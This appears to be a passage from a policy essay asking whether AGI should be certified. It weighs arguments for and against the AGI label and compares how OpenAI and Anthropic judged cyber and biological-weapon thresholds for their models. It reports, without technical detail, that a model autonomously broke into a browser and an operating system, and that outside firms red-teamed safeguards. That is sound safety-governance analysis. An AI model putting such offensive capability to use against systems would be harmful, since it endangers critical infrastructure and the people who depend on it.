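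The White House accord of 29 September also calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore comply with a rigorous examination and another with a lenient one. The criticism is sound, even though Desai's firm sells accredited assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

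A certificate for AI agents comes closest to having an expiry date. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the company AIUC have combined SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of the agents. AIUC-1 involves retesting every quarter, which suits AI much better than the five years for which OSHA recognises a laboratory.

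None of these pilots was designed to test whether a system is AGI. A validator could start the ten-domain trial as an ordinary OpenAI customer, using its own secret tasks and paid human participants. It couldn't certify a pass without the training records or a frozen model, but if Astra failed at routine bookkeeping, OpenAI would have to explain the failure or dispute the test.

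## Whether AGI should be certified at all

A proper test for AGI would take months of expert work, so someone would have to want the result enough to pay for it. People who have thought about this disagree over whether certification would be useful, useless or harmful.

### The case for a certifier

Whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived. Aguilera Briones argues that this moment can change company valuations, start or postpone regulation, redirect public research and affect whether governments build AI, buy it or depend on others for it. If nobody appoints someone else to decide, companies that profit from the decision will make it. People would distrust a safety standard written by the company it regulates, even if it were technically sound, and Aguilera Briones thinks definitions of AGI deserve the same suspicion.

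Advice from the consultancy Forrester shows how the label might change a company's behaviour. After announcing that AGI had arrived, Forrester suggested that clients write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", and said that this should change what their next planning meeting was about. A client that followed the advice would be changing its plans because of a term that Forrester itself had defined, applied and offered guidance on.

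Countries that import AI face a larger version of this problem, because they often import the categories that come with it. Aguilera Briones calls them "definition-takers" and proposes that they develop "definitional sovereignty", a state's capacity to contest an imported definition, certify systems against criteria it can justify to its own public, and revise those criteria under its own accountability. A government can do this without writing every definition itself. It could adopt a foreign definition but employ analysts who can show where it fails and advise against accepting a revision, or join the bodies that write the standards.

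Aguilera Briones applies this to Latin America. The nineteen countries in the region's AI index receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI, although they produce about 6.6% of the world's output. If a ministry there measures its progress with a foreign index of AI "maturity", it may spend scarce public money closing a gap that outsiders defined. The ministry would also find a bad definition harder to escape than a company would. Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate their AGI clause when it stopped suiting them, but a government that had borrowed the same definition would have had no part in the renegotiation.

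Shared definitions let countries compare results and recognise one another's audits, and they save small states the cost of writing standards. Aguilera Briones accepts this and objects only to adopting a definition without the capacity to question it. That is a good argument for employing people who can read a benchmark critically, but a weaker one for certifying AGI, because a ministry can challenge a maturity index without ruling on whether a model is AGI.

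### The case for dropping the label

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would tell the ministry to ignore the announcement. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an AI Snake Oil essay written after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, they argue that a company's declaration of AGI gives businesses and policymakers no reason to act differently, whatever definition the company uses.

They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because its explosion left no doubt that it worked and its use had immediate consequences. They expect AGI to have neither property. No particular level of ability marks a sudden change, and a new technology affects the economy only as people build products with it, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Electricity and computing took decades to spread, and even during the Industrial Revolution annual growth averaged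 less than 3%.

Their argument about definitions is a more direct challenge to certification. They sort the definitions into three groups and find a flaw in each:

- Some definitions depend on AI's effects, as the OpenAI Charter's does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a useful thing to know, but it describes the world as well as the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can answer the question.
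- Others ask whether a system understands and reasons as people do. Researchers can't observe this directly, and developers keep building systems that pass the substitute tests without having the quality the tests were meant to detect.
- The most common definitions rely on benchmark scores, which encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmark without being useful elsewhere.

They conclude that calling a system AGI can be meaningful only in retrospect. On this view, the ten-domain trial of desk work would show that a model could do certain tasks on the day of the test, but not that it was about to transform bookkeeping.

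Parts of the essay are dated. It notes that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel, and it was written before AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. Neither fact much weakens its main argument, that the economy absorbs new abilities slowly. The essay also concedes that it could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and calls for early warning systems for that. But it favors looking for self-improvement directly, since a system could be AGI without improving itself, or the reverse.

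AI's uneven abilities are another reason to drop the AGI label. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), says that "jagged intelligence", strong in some areas and weak in others, makes a single AGI breakthrough doubtful. He wants scientific evaluation of particular capabilities and risks because AI could already be dangerous. A certifier that waited for AI's weakest abilities to catch up could miss dangers from its strongest ones.

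Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a research goal and describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and whom it should serve. They recommend replacing AGI with several specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

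An official certificate could strengthen the illusion of consensus by endorsing one definition. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are addressing researchers, who can choose other goals but can't stop a chief executive from saying "AGI has arrived". People who hear that claim will still want to know whether to believe it.

### How an official verdict could do harm

Someone can think AGI matters and still oppose an official certifier. One danger is capture, in which the organisations being examined gain control of the examiner. Aguilera Briones, who wants more public control over definitions, suspects that every party capable of defining AGI has an interest in the verdict. The proposed answer is to have several certifiers and let outsiders challenge and revise the criteria. Several certifiers would be harder to capture than one, but a developer could choose the most lenient.

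A certificate could also make an open question look settled. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effects depend on what people do after a release, a certifier deciding on launch day could know little about those effects. A refusal might mislead people even more. A model might be refused certification as AGI because it failed a test of long-term memory, and a nervous public could conclude that it was harmless.

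Finally, developers might compete for the certificate for its prestige. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how researchers pursue top scores on popular benchmarks for money and reputation, even when the scores are a poor guide to performance in real use. They doubt that the benefits of the ARC tests outweighed this effect, since each new record attracted so much publicity. The title of "first certified AGI" would be a much bigger prize, and a company that wanted it might spend less time on safety.

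Companies already compete to say they have reached AGI, so it is unclear how much a certificate would intensify the race to build it. A strict certifier might slow them down by rejecting weak claims. Publishing a separate score for each ability, with no overall yes or no, would give companies a less attractive prize to compete for, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted a simple answer.

### Leaving it to buyers and users

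Fried reported that Brockman was ready to leave the verdict on Astra to users, and there is a serious case for doing so. Thousands of companies can try a model on their own invoices, contracts and software, with their own money at stake. They don't have to agree, and they can change their minds later. A certifier has to choose one set of tasks for everybody, while an accountant and a film studio can each test the tasks they care about. Futurum Group, an advisory firm that does business with technology companies, advises buyers to use developers' benchmark tables only to draw up a shortlist, and then to test the models on their own work with the safeguards they will be using.

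This works well for deciding what to buy. A hospital choosing appointment software doesn't need a theory of general intelligence, and customers will abandon a product that keeps losing appointments, whatever its maker calls it.

Buyers are less able to judge abilities that developers deliberately withhold. Futurum points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable hacking configurations for vetted users, so ordinary customers can't find out what the unrestricted models can do. A buyer's bad judgement can also harm other people. If someone uses a model to break into a power station, most of the victims will never have bought it. Investors may also pay for the promise of AGI long before anyone can see how useful a product is.

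### Safety thresholds in practice

If specific abilities are better to scrutinize than AGI, it should be possible to regulate a model's release without using the term "AGI". Developers already do this to some extent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy list dangerous abilities and require stronger safeguards when a model has them.

A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, announced that Astra was the first model to meet this threshold.

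Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored its use inside the company. None of these steps required anyone to decide whether Astra was AGI.

OpenAI's own experts supplied much of the evidence. According to OpenAI's system card, they had Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into one version in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

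Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. "Hardened" may have meant slightly different things in the two sets of tests, but Irregular's results alone would support the Critical rating less strongly than OpenAI's do. OpenAI therefore chose the more alarming reading, somewhat against its own interests, which makes the rating fairly credible.

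OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release, and it had an interest in concluding that they were. Four private firms had looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI had also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's abilities. But outsiders only supplied evidence, while an internal safety group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders made the decision.

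Anthropic sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

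The decision had been getting harder for months. Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a less expensive model, reported that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

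The wording of the threshold changed during the same year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a policy-tracking site, reports that CB-2 once concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the revised version, a model meets the threshold if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but on its face the new condition is harder to meet. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which may be the same revision. A company can have good reasons to improve a definition, but if it also runs the tests and announces the result, outsiders will find it hard to tell an improvement from a convenient adjustment.

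Anthropic published an outside evaluation of Mythos 5.2 by METR (2026), which examined the model before release under an unpaid agreement, using ordinary programming access and some information from the company. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. But the evaluation covered how well the model could do AI research, not biology. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the biology judgement for the previous version. It was limited to public evidence, and found that most of Anthropic's case rested on exercises in which the model had failed to give people expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. It called for third-party evaluations.

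| | OpenAI on Astra | Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Cyberattacks | New biological or chemical weapons |
| Company's verdict | Threshold reached | Higher threshold not reached |
| Access | Limited for advanced hacking | Public version has biology safeguards; others must apply |
| Outside checking | Irregular tested hacking ability; four firms tested safeguards | METR tested AI research ability, not biology |
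| Who made the final decision | OpenAI's leaders | Anthropic |

Based on the published record, the more reassuring verdict had the weaker outside check. It should have had the stronger one, because a verdict that spares a company new restrictions needs more checking than an admission that goes against the company's interests.

Anthropic kept its protections despite its verdict. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable, the public version of the model, has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes a similar pattern with Mythos 5. Anthropic introduced protections against both levels of risk, although it judged that the model had reached only the lower one. The essay proposes official warning levels between the two, which would fit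 Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of gradual change better than a single "AGI" threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that safeguards don't have to wait for a verdict on AGI, but dropping the term "AGI" doesn't remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own threshold, judged their own model and kept the power to revise the rules. Specific thresholds can still contain vague terms. OpenAI's, for example, doesn't say how many systems count as "many". But specific thresholds leave an outside judge less to settle. Experts can attack the same browser and compare results, while for AGI they would first have to agree on what to test.

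### Whether anything still depends on the word

The two main camps agree on more than they seem to. Aguilera Briones says that the label has power, while Narayanan and Kapoor say that it gives a sensible planner no useful information, and both claims can be true. Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies have "enormous incentives" to declare AGI, and that part of their valuations may depend on the promise of it. Aguilera Briones accepts that research on dangerous behaviour can proceed without deciding which systems are AGI, and claims that the definition must come first only where a right, a rule or a public verdict depends on it.

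They disagree about how many such cases there are. The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI was the clearest, but its published terms no longer depend on AGI. The main laws use computing power as their trigger, and the developers' safeguards depend on particular abilities. The remaining cases are mostly informal: investors' expectations, company plans, national strategies and public attention. These can matter a great deal, but there is little evidence that the September claims affected them.

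For now, that favours assigning scarce testers to hacking and biology, where a wrong verdict could put a dangerous model into general use. This could change if Congress passed a bill restricting systems with human-level abilities, or if two companies signed another contract like the one from 2019, because someone would again gain or lose depending on whether a system qualified. The drafters of the bill or contract would then need to name the test and an independent judge before any developer had a model to submit.
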